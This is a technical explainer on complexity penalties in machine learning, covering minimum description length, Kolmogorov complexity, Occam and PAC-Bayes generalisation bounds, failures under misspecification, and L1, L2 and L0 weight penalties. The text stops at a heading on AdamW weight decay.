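# Complexity penalties in machine learning: regularisation, minimum description length and where they fail

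## What a complexity penalty is and how it relates to code length

A complexity penalty, or regulariser, is a term in a machine-learning objective that grows with some measure of the model's complexity, such as the number of parameters, the size of the weights, or the number of bits needed to write the model down. Training with a penalty searches for a model that fits the data while keeping that measure low. The usual argument for it is a version of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well.

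Complexity penalties are a remedy for overfitting. A polynomial of degree n−1 or less can pass through any n points with different x-values, so minimising error alone can always bring the error to zero. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald explains that the high-degree curve tends to do very badly on a second set of points from the same source, because it has followed the random fluctuations of the first set. A straight line, on the other hand, may miss a real bend. Something in between, such as a cubic with small errors, usually predicts better than either.

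A penalised objective builds this compromise into training:

loss on the training data + λ × penalty

The designer chooses λ, a number of zero or more that sets how much weight complexity gets relative to fit. With λ = 0.1, an extra unit of complexity is worth adding only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.1. When λ is 0, only fit counts. When λ is very large, the data hardly matter and the least complex model is chosen. Each value in between yields a model that no other model beats on both fit and complexity. In practice, engineers try several values and keep the one whose model performs best on data held back from training.

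### From probabilities to bits

The objective adds prediction error and complexity, and coding theory lets us measure both in bits.

A code assigns each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s. In a prefix code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. For the symbols a, b and c, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code; 0, 10 and 01 do not. Short codewords are expensive. Once 0 stands for a, no other codeword can start with 0, and that rules out half of all binary strings. A codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^(−L) of them in the same way, and since these fractions cannot overlap, their sum cannot exceed one. This is Kraft's inequality:

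Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, summing over all messages x

Every prefix code defines approximate probabilities P(x) = 2^(−L(x)), where L(x) is the length of x's codeword in bits, because these numbers lie between zero and one and sum to at most one. Conversely, for any distribution P there is a prefix code that gives x a codeword of −log2 P(x) bits, rounded up. For example, an event of probability 1/8 gets three bits. Rounding aside, if the data come from P, no other prefix code has a shorter average length.

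Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers and language models, is such a code length. The model gives a probability to every possible label or next word, and the loss adds up −log of the probability it gave to each one that occurred. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs and the model, but only the sender has the labels. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is within one bit of the total number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training labels in ten classes. Without a model, each label takes log2 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, for a total of about 199,000 bits. A model that gave the correct digit a probability of 0.9 every time would reduce the total to about 9,100 bits.

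Arithmetic coding converts a language model's probabilities into code lengths. It assigns each text an interval between 0 and 1 as wide as the model's probability for that text, then transmits a binary fraction that identifies the interval. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives a code length of at most −log2 p + 2 bits for a text of probability p. The paper also proves a converse: any efficient compressor whose codewords keep the texts in alphabetical order yields an efficient next-word predictor whose expected loss is no greater than the compressor's average code length. Without the ordering condition, the converse fails if one-way functions exist, as cryptographers widely believe.

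This accounting assumes that the receiver already has the model. Strictly speaking, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out, the bits for the model's parameters belong in the total too. A two-part code includes them. It sends the model h first and then the data D, encoded with the model's help:

L(h) − log2 P(D | h)

The first term is a complexity penalty and the second is the training loss. The minimum description length (MDL) principle says to choose the model with the smallest total. Under this rule, parameters that take more bits to describe must save correspondingly more bits on the data (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*).

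Kraft's inequality applies to the code for models just as it does to the code for data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) draws the consequence that at most 2^k models can have a description of k bits or fewer. A code for models is therefore equivalent to a prior, a probability distribution over models fixed before anyone sees the data, with π(h) = 2^(−L(h)). Putting this into the two-part code gives

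−log2 π(h) − log2 P(D | h) = −log2 [π(h) × P(D | h)]

By Bayes' rule, the model that minimises the right-hand side is the one with the highest probability given the data. By the same reasoning, a penalty λR(h) corresponds to a prior proportional to 2^(−λR(h)). For instance, penalising the square of a weight amounts to using a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and a larger λ makes the bell narrower. Grünwald and Roos (2019) note in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that some useful penalties correspond to functions that cannot be scaled to sum to one, so they are priors only in a loose sense. One can also use a prior in this way without believing it. Grünwald defends the preference for short descriptions as a strategy for small samples and rejects the claim that simple models are more likely to be true.

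On this reading, the objective is a real code length only when λ = 1 (or 1/n if the software averages the loss over n examples, as is usual). *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) shows that this penalty can be too weak. Its worst-case analysis covers yes-or-no classification with noisy labels and makes no assumption about how the labels depart from the best available rule. With λ = 1, the error can stay above that of the best rule no matter how many examples there are, a result that sharpens earlier work by Grünwald and Langford. Letting λ grow with the square root of the number of examples removes the problem, but if λ grows in proportion to the number itself, with a large enough factor, the error can approach one half, which is no better than guessing.

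### A worked example: 1,000 coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and wants to send the results. One model assumes the coin is fair. It gives every sequence probability 2^(−1000), so the message takes 1,000 bits, and there is no parameter to send. A second model has an adjustable bias θ, the probability of heads, which the sender fits to the data.

With 700 heads the best fit is θ = 0.7. Each head then takes −log2 0.7 ≈ 0.515 bits and each tail −log2 0.3 ≈ 1.737 bits, so the whole sequence takes about 881 bits. The receiver also needs to know θ. Stating the exact number of heads, from 0 to 1,000, would take about 10 bits. Grünwald explains that half of that is enough, because n tosses cannot determine the bias much more precisely than to within 1/√n, so a grid of values for θ spaced about that far apart loses almost nothing in fit. For 1,000 tosses the grid has roughly 32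 values, and choosing one of them takes ½ log2 1000 ≈ 5 bits. (The exact figure depends on the code; Grünwald and Roos give the complexity of the coin model as ½ log n to within a constant.) The total is about 886 bits, which is 114 fewer than the 1,000 bits needed with a fair coin.

With 520 heads, the best fit is θ = 0.52, which shortens the sequence to 998.8 bits. The fitted model never needs more bits than the fair coin to describe the tosses, because θ = 0.5 is among its options. But including the parameter brings the total to about 1,004 bits, more than the fair coin needs. When there are more heads than tails, the fitted model gives a shorter total only from 542 heads upward. Someone who looked only at the loss would have declared the coin biased in both cases.

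The comparison is fair only if the two parties agree on their code before the tosses. Afterwards, anyone can devise a code in which the single digit 1 stands for the sequence that came up.

The reasoning that gave 5 bits gives (k/2) log2 n bits for a model with k parameters, but only if different parameter values always produce different distributions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that neural networks violate this assumption, so the classical theory does not apply to them. Counting the bits a network takes up in memory does not help either, because almost any network would then take more bits to send than the labels it is meant to compress. A network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier compare this with the 166,000 bits needed to send, without a model, the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs.

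### Kolmogorov complexity

A coin model can exploit only one kind of regularity, an imbalance between heads and tails. Grünwald gives the example of the string 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A code based on a coin with the right bias would need about 8,100 bits for those 10,000 digits, yet a one-line program prints them all. The most general measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, allows any program as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that prints x and then halts.

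Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2^(m+1) strings can have descriptions of m bits or fewer, so at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all strings of a given length can be compressed by more than k bits. For example, the chance of compressing a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

The definition depends on the choice of language, though only up to a point. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

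|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

This is the invariance theorem. It holds because a program in B becomes a program in A when preceded by an interpreter for B written in A, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x. The constant hardly matters for long data, but for small samples it can exceed the differences in code length between the candidate models, and the choice of language may then decide which model counts as simplest.

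A more serious obstacle is that no program can compute K. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above N. Writing the number N into that program takes only about log2 N bits, so for large N the program is far shorter than N bits, yet it prints a string that no program of N bits or fewer can print. Ordinary compression software gives upper limits on K, but no general method can prove that a shorter program does not exist.

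Kolmogorov complexity (K) is therefore an ideal. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) shows that if K were available as the penalty, the resulting two-part code would match or beat any other on every dataset, up to a constant. Practical penalties use narrower codes with computable lengths, and each misses some regularities.

The idea of learning as compression began with Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 that the ultimate model of a data sequence is the shortest program that prints it. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same measure of complexity within a few years. In 1968 Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a practical criterion for sorting data into classes, which Wallace developed into the minimum message length principle. According to Grünwald, Wallace did not know of Kolmogorov complexity at the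 time. Jorma Rissanen, who did know of it, introduced the term MDL in 1978 and analysed the two-part code. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the approach to neural networks in 1993, using a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe a distribution over weights instead of exact values.

### What designers want from a penalty

A complexity penalty is usually a means to another goal, often accuracy on new data. Generalisation bounds, theorems that limit how far error on new data can exceed training error, connect this accuracy to description length under certain assumptions. Researchers who want to understand a network may penalise the number of its active components in the hope that each remaining one does a recognisable job. Others want the model to learn the intended rule. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and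 colleagues, 2025) uses artificial languages, including one in which each string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. A network can approximate this pattern on its training strings without learning to match the two counts exactly.

A model may have any one of these qualities without the others, and it may have a low score with none of them. Here, proxy simplicity means a low score on the complexity measure without the quality that the measure was meant to stand for. Abudy and colleagues describe an extreme case. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights is very small for a network with a single weight, but in principle the digits of that weight could encode the entire training set. Similarly, a penalty on the size of weights can be smaller for a weight that takes more bits to write down. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000 rather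 than 1/10. Counting the bits more accurately would fix these problems, but it would not help when the shortest rule that fits the data differs from the rule the designers had in mind.

Models can also become simple without an explicit penalty. Shaw and colleagues note that large networks often generalise surprisingly well when trained on the loss alone, even with far more parameters than the data seem to need. Part of the explanation may be simplicity bias, the tendency of an architecture and its optimiser to find simple functions without any penalty in the objective. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) calls this effect implicit regularisation and relies on it to justify leaving the model's length out of its objective. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that how far Occam-style reasoning explains the success of such networks is still disputed. Because a model can become simple without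 a penalty, a simple model at the end of a penalised training run is weak evidence that the penalty made it simple. Testing this requires a second run with the same data, architecture and optimiser, but with λ set to zero.

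## Why shorter models should predict better, and what the proofs assume

There are few short descriptions, so few models can have one, and those few are unlikely to include one that fits a large dataset by luck. Most proofs that simple models predict well are versions of this counting argument. The most basic version gives the Occam bound, a formula that converts a model's description length in bits into a limit on its error on new data.

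### The Occam bound

Suppose that examples come independently from one unchanging source, and that a model's error is the fraction of examples it gets wrong. Take a single model that someone wrote down before seeing any data. Its training error on n examples is an average of n independent results, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its long-run value. The probability that the training error falls more than ε below the true error, meaning the error rate on new data from the same source, is at most

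e^(−2nε²)

For n = 100,000 and ε = 0.0039 this is about 5%, so with 95% confidence the training error is at most 0.4 percentage points below the true error.

Training does not work with a single model, though. It searches through many and keeps one because its training error is low, and among a million useless models some will do well by chance. The proof therefore has to cover all of them at once. It uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. An equal failure probability for each of infinitely many models would add up to infinity, so the proof divides a total allowance δ unequally and gives a model with a K-bit description the share 2^(−K) × δ. By Kraft's inequality these shares sum to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to 2^(−K) × δ and solving for ε gives the margin. With probability at least 1 −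 δ, every model in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford) states the bound for any prior on a countable set of classifiers and credits it to "Occam's razor", a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of Kolmogorov complexity as K and, in practice, replaces it with the model's compressed size.

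For 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Description length | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.019 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.059 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.59 |
| 1 megabyte (8 million bits) | 5.3 |

A 1,000-bit model with a training error of 3% has a true error of at most about 9%. The margin for the one-megabyte model is 5.3, and since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is empty. This happens for models longer than about 36 kilobytes. A long model may still predict very well for reasons that the counting argument does not cover, so an empty bound is not evidence against it.

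The margin grows slowly as more models are compared, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Goldblum and colleagues imagine an engineer who compares 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples. Singling out one of them takes fewer than 27 bits, and the formula gives a margin of about 2.4 percentage points at 99% confidence (their own figure is a looser 3.4). They use this to explain why years of competition on the same public test sets have done little to make the winning scores misleading.

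### Charging for a distribution over models

The Occam bound charges for the exact description of one model, yet a small change to a network's weights often makes no difference to its predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") exploit this slack by scoring a distribution over models. One fixes a prior P before seeing the data. After training one may choose any distribution Q, such as a narrow bell curve around each trained weight, and make each prediction with a model drawn at random from Q. In a standard form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

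average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models that have little probability under P.

The proof replaces the union bound with an average over the prior. The gap is the difference between a model's true error and its training error. For any fixed model, the average of e^(2n × gap²) over all possible training sets is at most 2√n. This is still true after averaging over P as well, because P does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the P-average of e^(2n × gap²) exceeds 2√n/δ on the actual training set is then at most δ. To move from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that, for any function f, the Q-average of f is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the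 P-average of e^f. Choosing f = 2n × gap² and rearranging gives the bound.

If Q puts all its weight on one model of prior probability 2^(−K), the divergence is K ln 2, and the result is the Occam bound with a slightly larger logarithmic term. Yang and colleagues point out that, for any Q, the divergence measures the code length needed to send a random draw from Q to a receiver who knows P. Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A trained value of 0.5 that can vary by about 0.1 without harm then takes 2.8 bits to send. If it can vary by only 0.01, it takes 6.1 bits. Storing the same weight in the usual computer format takes 32 bits.

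This saving has let PAC-Bayes methods produce informative bounds even for some networks with more parameters than training examples. However, the guarantee covers the average over networks drawn at random from Q, not the single trained network.

### The Bayesian version

A related argument has no explicit penalty. David MacKay, who made it well known in machine learning in the early 1990s, compared models by their evidence, the probability that a model gives to the observed data after averaging over its parameters:

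P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

The probabilities a model assigns to all possible datasets D must sum to one. A flexible model can account for many datasets, so it has to give each one a low probability. A rigid model concentrates its probability on a few, and has the higher evidence if the observed data are among them.

The 1,000 coin tosses illustrate this. A fair coin puts about 95% of its probability on results between 469 and 531 heads. An adjustable coin, whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, gives every number of heads the same probability, 1 in 1,001. If 520 heads come up, the evidence favours the fair coin, which gave that result a probability of 0.0113, about 11 times as high, even though the adjustable coin can fit the tosses better. With 700 heads, the fair coin's probability is below 10^(−37) and the evidence strongly favours the adjustable coin. Encoding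 the sequence with 520 heads using the adjustable coin takes about 1,003.5 bits, almost the same as with the two-part code, even though this encoding doesn't transmit a parameter.

Evidence penalises models whose predictions are spread widely, and these need not be the models with the most parameters. A model with a thousand parameters makes narrow predictions, and is penalised little, if its prior holds nearly all of them close to zero. A single parameter with a vague prior can be penalised heavily, and making the prior vaguer still lowers the evidence further without changing the best fit. The result therefore depends on the prior over parameters as much as the Occam bound depends on the code. The argument also ranks models only by the probability they give to the data, so it does not show that the highest-ranked model will make the fewest mistakes.

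### Short in which language?

The proof of the Occam bound requires description lengths only to satisfy Kraft's inequality, so any code that does so will work if it is fixed before anyone sees the data. If the code is chosen afterwards, the bound no longer holds. In the coin example, giving a table of 100,000 coin-flip labels a one-bit name after seeing them would make the formula put the true error below 0.5%, when it is actually 50%.

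Even with a code fixed in advance, the bound does not favour any particular notion of simplicity. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi, 2010) shows this with a deliberately absurd set of models. It lists all programs in order and keeps only those whose serial number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples, n. For n = 100,000 there are 9,592 such primes, and already at m = 7 the serial number is about 2.3 million bits long. If one of these programs classifies all 100,000 examples correctly, its true error is below about 0.012% with 95% confidence, because there were so few candidates. The guarantee does not depend on m^(m^m) being a short description, since a list of 9,592 long programs picked at random would give the same guarantee, as long as the list came before the data.

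In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann proved, as a parody, a theorem closely parallel to that of Blumer and colleagues. Read the same way, it would support an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that his construction is not well defined. It calls for the most complex hypotheses in a class, but a hypothesis can have endlessly many representations, so there may be no longest one. They add that complexity has a minimum of zero. A learner that raises its complexity limit step by step will eventually include the correct rule, whatever it is, while an arbitrary list of long programs may never contain it. This is a practical advantage of starting with short hypotheses, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that it does not make them more likely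 to be true. They quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, considers the dependence on language the deeper problem. Any hypothesis that is short in one language is long in some other language. For general-purpose languages, the invariance theorem limits the difference to a constant, but that constant can be large enough to make the bound useless. If the interpreter between two languages takes 100,000 bits, a model of 1,000 bits in one may need 101,000 in the other, and with 100,000 examples its margin rises from 0.059 to 0.59.

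His alternative is to measure the complexity of whole classes of models. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. It depends on which labellings the class can produce, not on the notation used to describe its members. It can also differ greatly from the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have one adjustable parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because a suitable α can reproduce the labels of arbitrarily large sets of points.

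In a sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) uses this measure to defend complexity penalties without assuming that the world is simple. The method he defends, structural risk minimisation, divides a rich class into a sequence of smaller ones, each with a finite VC dimension. It then minimises training error plus a penalty that is, up to a constant factor,

√((VC dimension of the subclass − ln w − ln δ) / n)

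where w is a weight that the designer gives to the subclass in advance. If every subclass holds just one model, the VC dimension no longer matters and the weights give the Occam bound. With these subclasses, a learner gets two guarantees even for a class of infinite VC dimension: its training error indicates its true error, and its true error comes close to the best in the class. Sterkenburg proves that minimising training error alone cannot provide them for such a class. Someone who wants the guarantees therefore has a reason to trade fit for simplicity whether or not the truth is simple. He concedes that no theorem rules out some other method that would achieve the same without a penalty.

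The designer still has to choose the subclasses. Putting straight boundaries before curved ones gives a better guarantee if the best boundary is straight and a slightly worse one if it is curved. Nothing in the theory indicates which to expect, so the defence supports using a penalty but not any particular one.

### No free lunch

If nothing is known about the problem, no choice of penalty is better than another. Suppose there are eight possible inputs with yes-or-no labels, and six of them appear in the training data. If all 256 labellings are equally likely, the two missing labels are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, whatever the other six are, so any prediction for a missing label has a 50% chance of being right. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the general result in the 1990s. Averaged over all labellings, every learner is exactly 50% accurate on examples it has not seen,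 so a learner that picks the simplest rule that fits does no better on average than one that picks the most complicated.

This no-free-lunch theorem is compatible with the Occam bound, which also holds when labels are random. Every model has a true error of 50% on random labels, so with 100,000 training examples the bound implies that, 95% of the time, no 1,000-bit model gets its training error below about 44%. The bound guarantees that a short model which fits the training data well will also predict new examples well, but not that such a model exists.

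Goldblum and colleagues answer that the average over all labellings is an average over noise, because nearly all labellings are incompressible and so have no pattern to learn. They make this explicit by proving a version of the theorem for labels drawn uniformly at random from C classes. With high probability, every classifier has a training cross-entropy of at least ln C (the value for pure guessing) minus a term that is roughly the classifier's own description length divided by n.

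The same team also trained networks on datasets with real labels (CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100 and a range of tabular datasets) and used the networks to compress those labels. On most of the datasets, the combined length of the network and the compressed labels was well below that of the uncompressed labels, which would almost never happen with random labels. In another experiment, they rearranged tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into small images, one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on them. These networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, and the tables had no such structure. The networks still predicted well, and bounds based on their compressed size came close to the measured error.

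These results show that the no-free-lunch theorem is not a practical objection to preferring simple models, because its central assumption is false for the data people work with. They also support keeping a flexible model class and adding a mild preference for simplicity. In one test, a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that rose with the degree of each term did at least about as well as a low-degree polynomial on small samples and a high-degree one on large samples. But compressibility shows only that some model is shorter than the labels it explains. Many models may be shorter than the same labels, and the experiments do not show that the shortest is the most accurate.

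### When no model in the class is correct

Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved a classic guarantee for the MDL principle itself in 1991. *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models* (Takeishi and Takeuchi, 2024) gives a version for supervised learning. The rule multiplies the model's bits by a factor α greater than 1. The distance between the chosen distribution and the true one is then, on average, at most the number of extra bits per example that the resulting code uses compared with a code based on the true distribution. If the model class contains the true distribution, or comes arbitrarily close to it, this excess normally shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Takeishi and Takeuchi apply the theorem to a simple network with d inputs in which only the output weights are trained. They obtain a bound whose main term is of order d² log n / n, where n is the number of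 examples, however many weights there are.

If the truth lies outside the class, the excess never disappears, and the model with the shortest total description can stay worse than another in the class however much data there is. Grünwald and Langford proved this by constructing a case in which the class contains one good classifier, with an error rate of, say, 20%, and an infinite list of bad ones, each with an error rate of 35%. Every bad classifier is right on the easy examples. On each hard example, a bad classifier is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the other bad ones, so 70% of the examples must be hard to give an error rate of 35%.

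About 70,000 of 100,000 examples are hard. A particular bad classifier has a 2^(−70,000) chance of getting all of them right, but the list is endless, and one that does will appear in roughly the first 2^70,000 entries. Identifying it takes about 70,000 bits, the logarithm of its position. The good classifier takes only a few bits to identify, but it makes about 20,000 mistakes, and telling the receiver where they are takes H(0.2) ≈ 0.722 bits per example, where H(μ) = −μ log2 μ − (1 − μ) log2(1 − μ).

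| | Good classifier | Lucky bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to identify it | a few | about 70,000 |
| Bits to correct its training mistakes | about 72,200 | 0 |
| Total description length | about 72,200 | about 70,000 |
| Error on new data | 20% | 35% |
| Limit from the Occam bound (δ = 0.05) | about 20.5% | about 49% |

MDL selects the lucky classifier. With ten times as many examples, both totals are ten times as large, so their order doesn't change, though the lucky classifier is now a different one, much further down the list. MDL's error therefore stays at 35% however much data arrives, while the best possible error is 20%. In this construction the gap can approach 16 percentage points. If the good classifier has an error rate of 1%, MDL can end up at 4%. Grünwald and Langford prove the same for Bayesian learning that keeps the whole posterior (the updated probabilities of all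 the classifiers) and lets the classifiers vote.

The last row of the table shows that the counting argument is sound here. The Occam bound correctly allows for a large error in a classifier that took 70,000 bits to pick out, and a learner that minimises the bound chooses the good one. Grünwald and Langford prove that this learner always approaches the best error in the class. MDL goes wrong because it gives a bit of model the same weight as a bit of data. Equal weighting is right if the code for the data matches how mistakes occur. Here the code is designed for mistakes that are equally likely on every example, but the bad classifiers make all of theirs on the hard ones.

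The result requires a class with infinite VC dimension and a prior that falls off slowly along the list. A steeper prior reduces the damage, but giving the good classifier a large prior probability does not help. Bayesian learning would settle on the good classifier from almost any prior if the probability model were correct, but when the model is wrong, the choice of prior can matter even with unlimited data. Grünwald and Langford accept that more sensible codes for realistic models might avoid the problem. They also describe their method of converting yes-or-no classifiers into probabilities as a weak point, since it is more commonly used for classifiers with graded outputs.

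### The proposed repair

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows similar behaviour in ordinary curve fitting, by simulation and without a proof. Half of the data points had x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y equal to random noise around zero. The other half lay exactly at (0, 0). The best prediction is therefore y = 0 everywhere, which the simplest available model, a constant, can express. Yet Bayesian averaging over polynomials of degree 0 to 50 produced a wiggly curve from 100 points, and in the main experiments the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the sample grew. The models wrongly assumed the same amount of noise at every x. The same method worked very well without the points at (0, 0).

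The failure arises because a blend of polynomials can match the uneven noise better than any single polynomial with constant noise. If the polynomials all pass close to (0, 0) but disagree elsewhere, the blend's predictions have little spread at x = 0 and more spread away from it. The blend therefore gives the data a higher probability than even the best model in the class. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The blend achieves an excellent code length, but its average curve, which one would use to predict y, is poor. They say that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about the code length.

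Their remedy is to learn more slowly from the data. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before combining it with the prior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. In a two-part code, a learning rate of η is equivalent to multiplying the model's bits by 1/η, a complexity penalty with λ = 1/η. The right η depends on the unknown truth. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, estimates it by going through the data in order and checking how well the posterior from the earlier points predicts the next one. In its basic form it scores the average loss of individual models drawn from the posterior instead of the loss of the blend, so hypercompression doesn't improve the score. In the polynomial example it chose η ≈ 0.4, or λ ≈ 2.5, and the fitted curve was good. Across their simulations the SafeBayes methods did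 far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. Choosing η by Bayesian methods failed because it left the penalty much too weak. They left open whether real datasets cause the same problem.

A fixed learning rate below 1 does not solve the problem in every case. In the classification example, λ = 2.5 raises the lucky classifier's penalty to 175,000 bits, so MDL selects the good one. But if the good classifier's error rate is 1% instead of 20%, the same construction can still make MDL with λ = 2.5 select a classifier with an error rate of 1.6%. For any constant λ, there is a good classifier accurate enough for this to happen, because H(μ)/μ grows without limit as μ approaches zero. This agrees with Zhu and Srebro's finding that a worst-case guarantee requires λ to grow with the amount of data.

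## Penalties on the size and number of weights

Common complexity penalties are calculated from a model's weights, and few training runs use a penalty based on the model's length in bits. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, L1 is the sum of their absolute values, and L0 is the number of nonzero weights. Each corresponds to a prior over weights.

| Penalty | Added to the loss | Gradient for a weight w | Matching prior |
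|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | λ × sum of squares | 2λw | Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance 1/(2λ) |
| L1 | λ × sum of absolute values | λ with the sign of w | Laplace, with a sharp peak at zero and scale 1/λ |
| L0 | λ × number of non-zero weights | 0 (undefined at w = 0) | a spike at exactly zero plus an even spread over all other values |

The variance and scale in the table assume a loss that uses natural logarithms and sums over examples. The even spread in the L0 prior cannot sum to one. A spike-and-slab prior avoids this by using a broad but finite spread.

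### Why L1 produces zeros

Suppose a weight w adds ½(w − b)² to the training loss, so that b is its best value without a penalty. With a penalty, the best value becomes:

- L2: b / (1 + 2λ)
- L1: b moved towards zero by λ, or exactly zero if |b| ≤ λ
- L0: b unchanged if |b| > √(2λ), and zero otherwise

For λ = 0.5 this gives:

| Best value without a penalty | With L2 | With L1 | With L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
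| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

L1 produces zeros because its slope stays constant as a weight approaches zero. Suppose b is positive and w moves from zero to a small value d. The loss falls by about b × d and the L1 penalty rises by λ × d, so if b is below λ, the move increases the total of loss and penalty. The L2 penalty rises by only λ × d², which is negligible for small d, so a small enough move away from zero always reduces the total.

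The zeros come from choosing the most probable value of each weight. A weight drawn at random from the Laplace prior is almost never exactly zero. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't reach exact zeros either. If each step moves a weight by 0.001 towards zero, a weight of 0.0004 moves to −0.0006 and then back to 0.0004. Engineers therefore apply the L1 rule above, known as soft thresholding, after each step, or delete the small weights at the end.

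L1 also shrinks the weights that it keeps, as the last row of the table shows. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer L0 for models of how materials deform: L1 penalises the size of parameters, whereas the aim there is to have few of them. (Researchers also apply L1 to activations, the outputs of a network's units, to make them easier to interpret, and Abudy and colleagues compare L1 and L2 with a description-length penalty on their artificial languages.)

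### Training with a count of weights

The L0 penalty has a gradient of zero at every non-zero weight, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Trying every subset of weights is infeasible, since 1,000 weights have 2^1000 subsets. Louizos and colleagues avoid both problems in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) by multiplying each weight by a random gate z between 0 and 1 and training the probability that the gate is open.

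To sample a gate, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + ln α) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × s − 0.1))

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each gate has its own trainable α, and β is a constant. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1, so the gate has a real chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. These are the constants that *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) takes from Louizos and colleagues, together with β = 2/3. With them,

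probability that z is not zero = sigmoid(ln α + 1.6)

A gate with ln α = 0 is fully closed 17% of the time, fully open 17% of the time and partly open otherwise. At ln α = −4 it is at least partly open only 8% of the time. Summing the probability that each gate is at least partly open gives the expected number of non-zero weights. This sum is a smooth function of the α values, and λ times the sum replaces the L0 penalty. *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024) uses the same construction for a matrix of coefficients.

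The training loss influences α as well. For a given u, a gate that lands between 0 and 1 varies smoothly with α, so gradient descent can open the gate further if that reduces the loss. After training, the gate no longer has a random part and takes the value 1.2 × sigmoid(ln α) − 0.1, again clipped to between 0 and 1. It is exactly zero whenever ln α is below about −2.4.

*Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2019) used these gates in a small network that learns equations. It lists two advantages: large weights incur no extra penalty, and training needs no final stage to set small weights to zero. However, the gates double the number of trainable parameters. According to *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Louizos and colleagues also showed that their objective is a special case of a variational bound under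 a spike-and-slab prior. This connects the count of weights to the coding arguments for complexity penalties.

### Weight decay in AdamW

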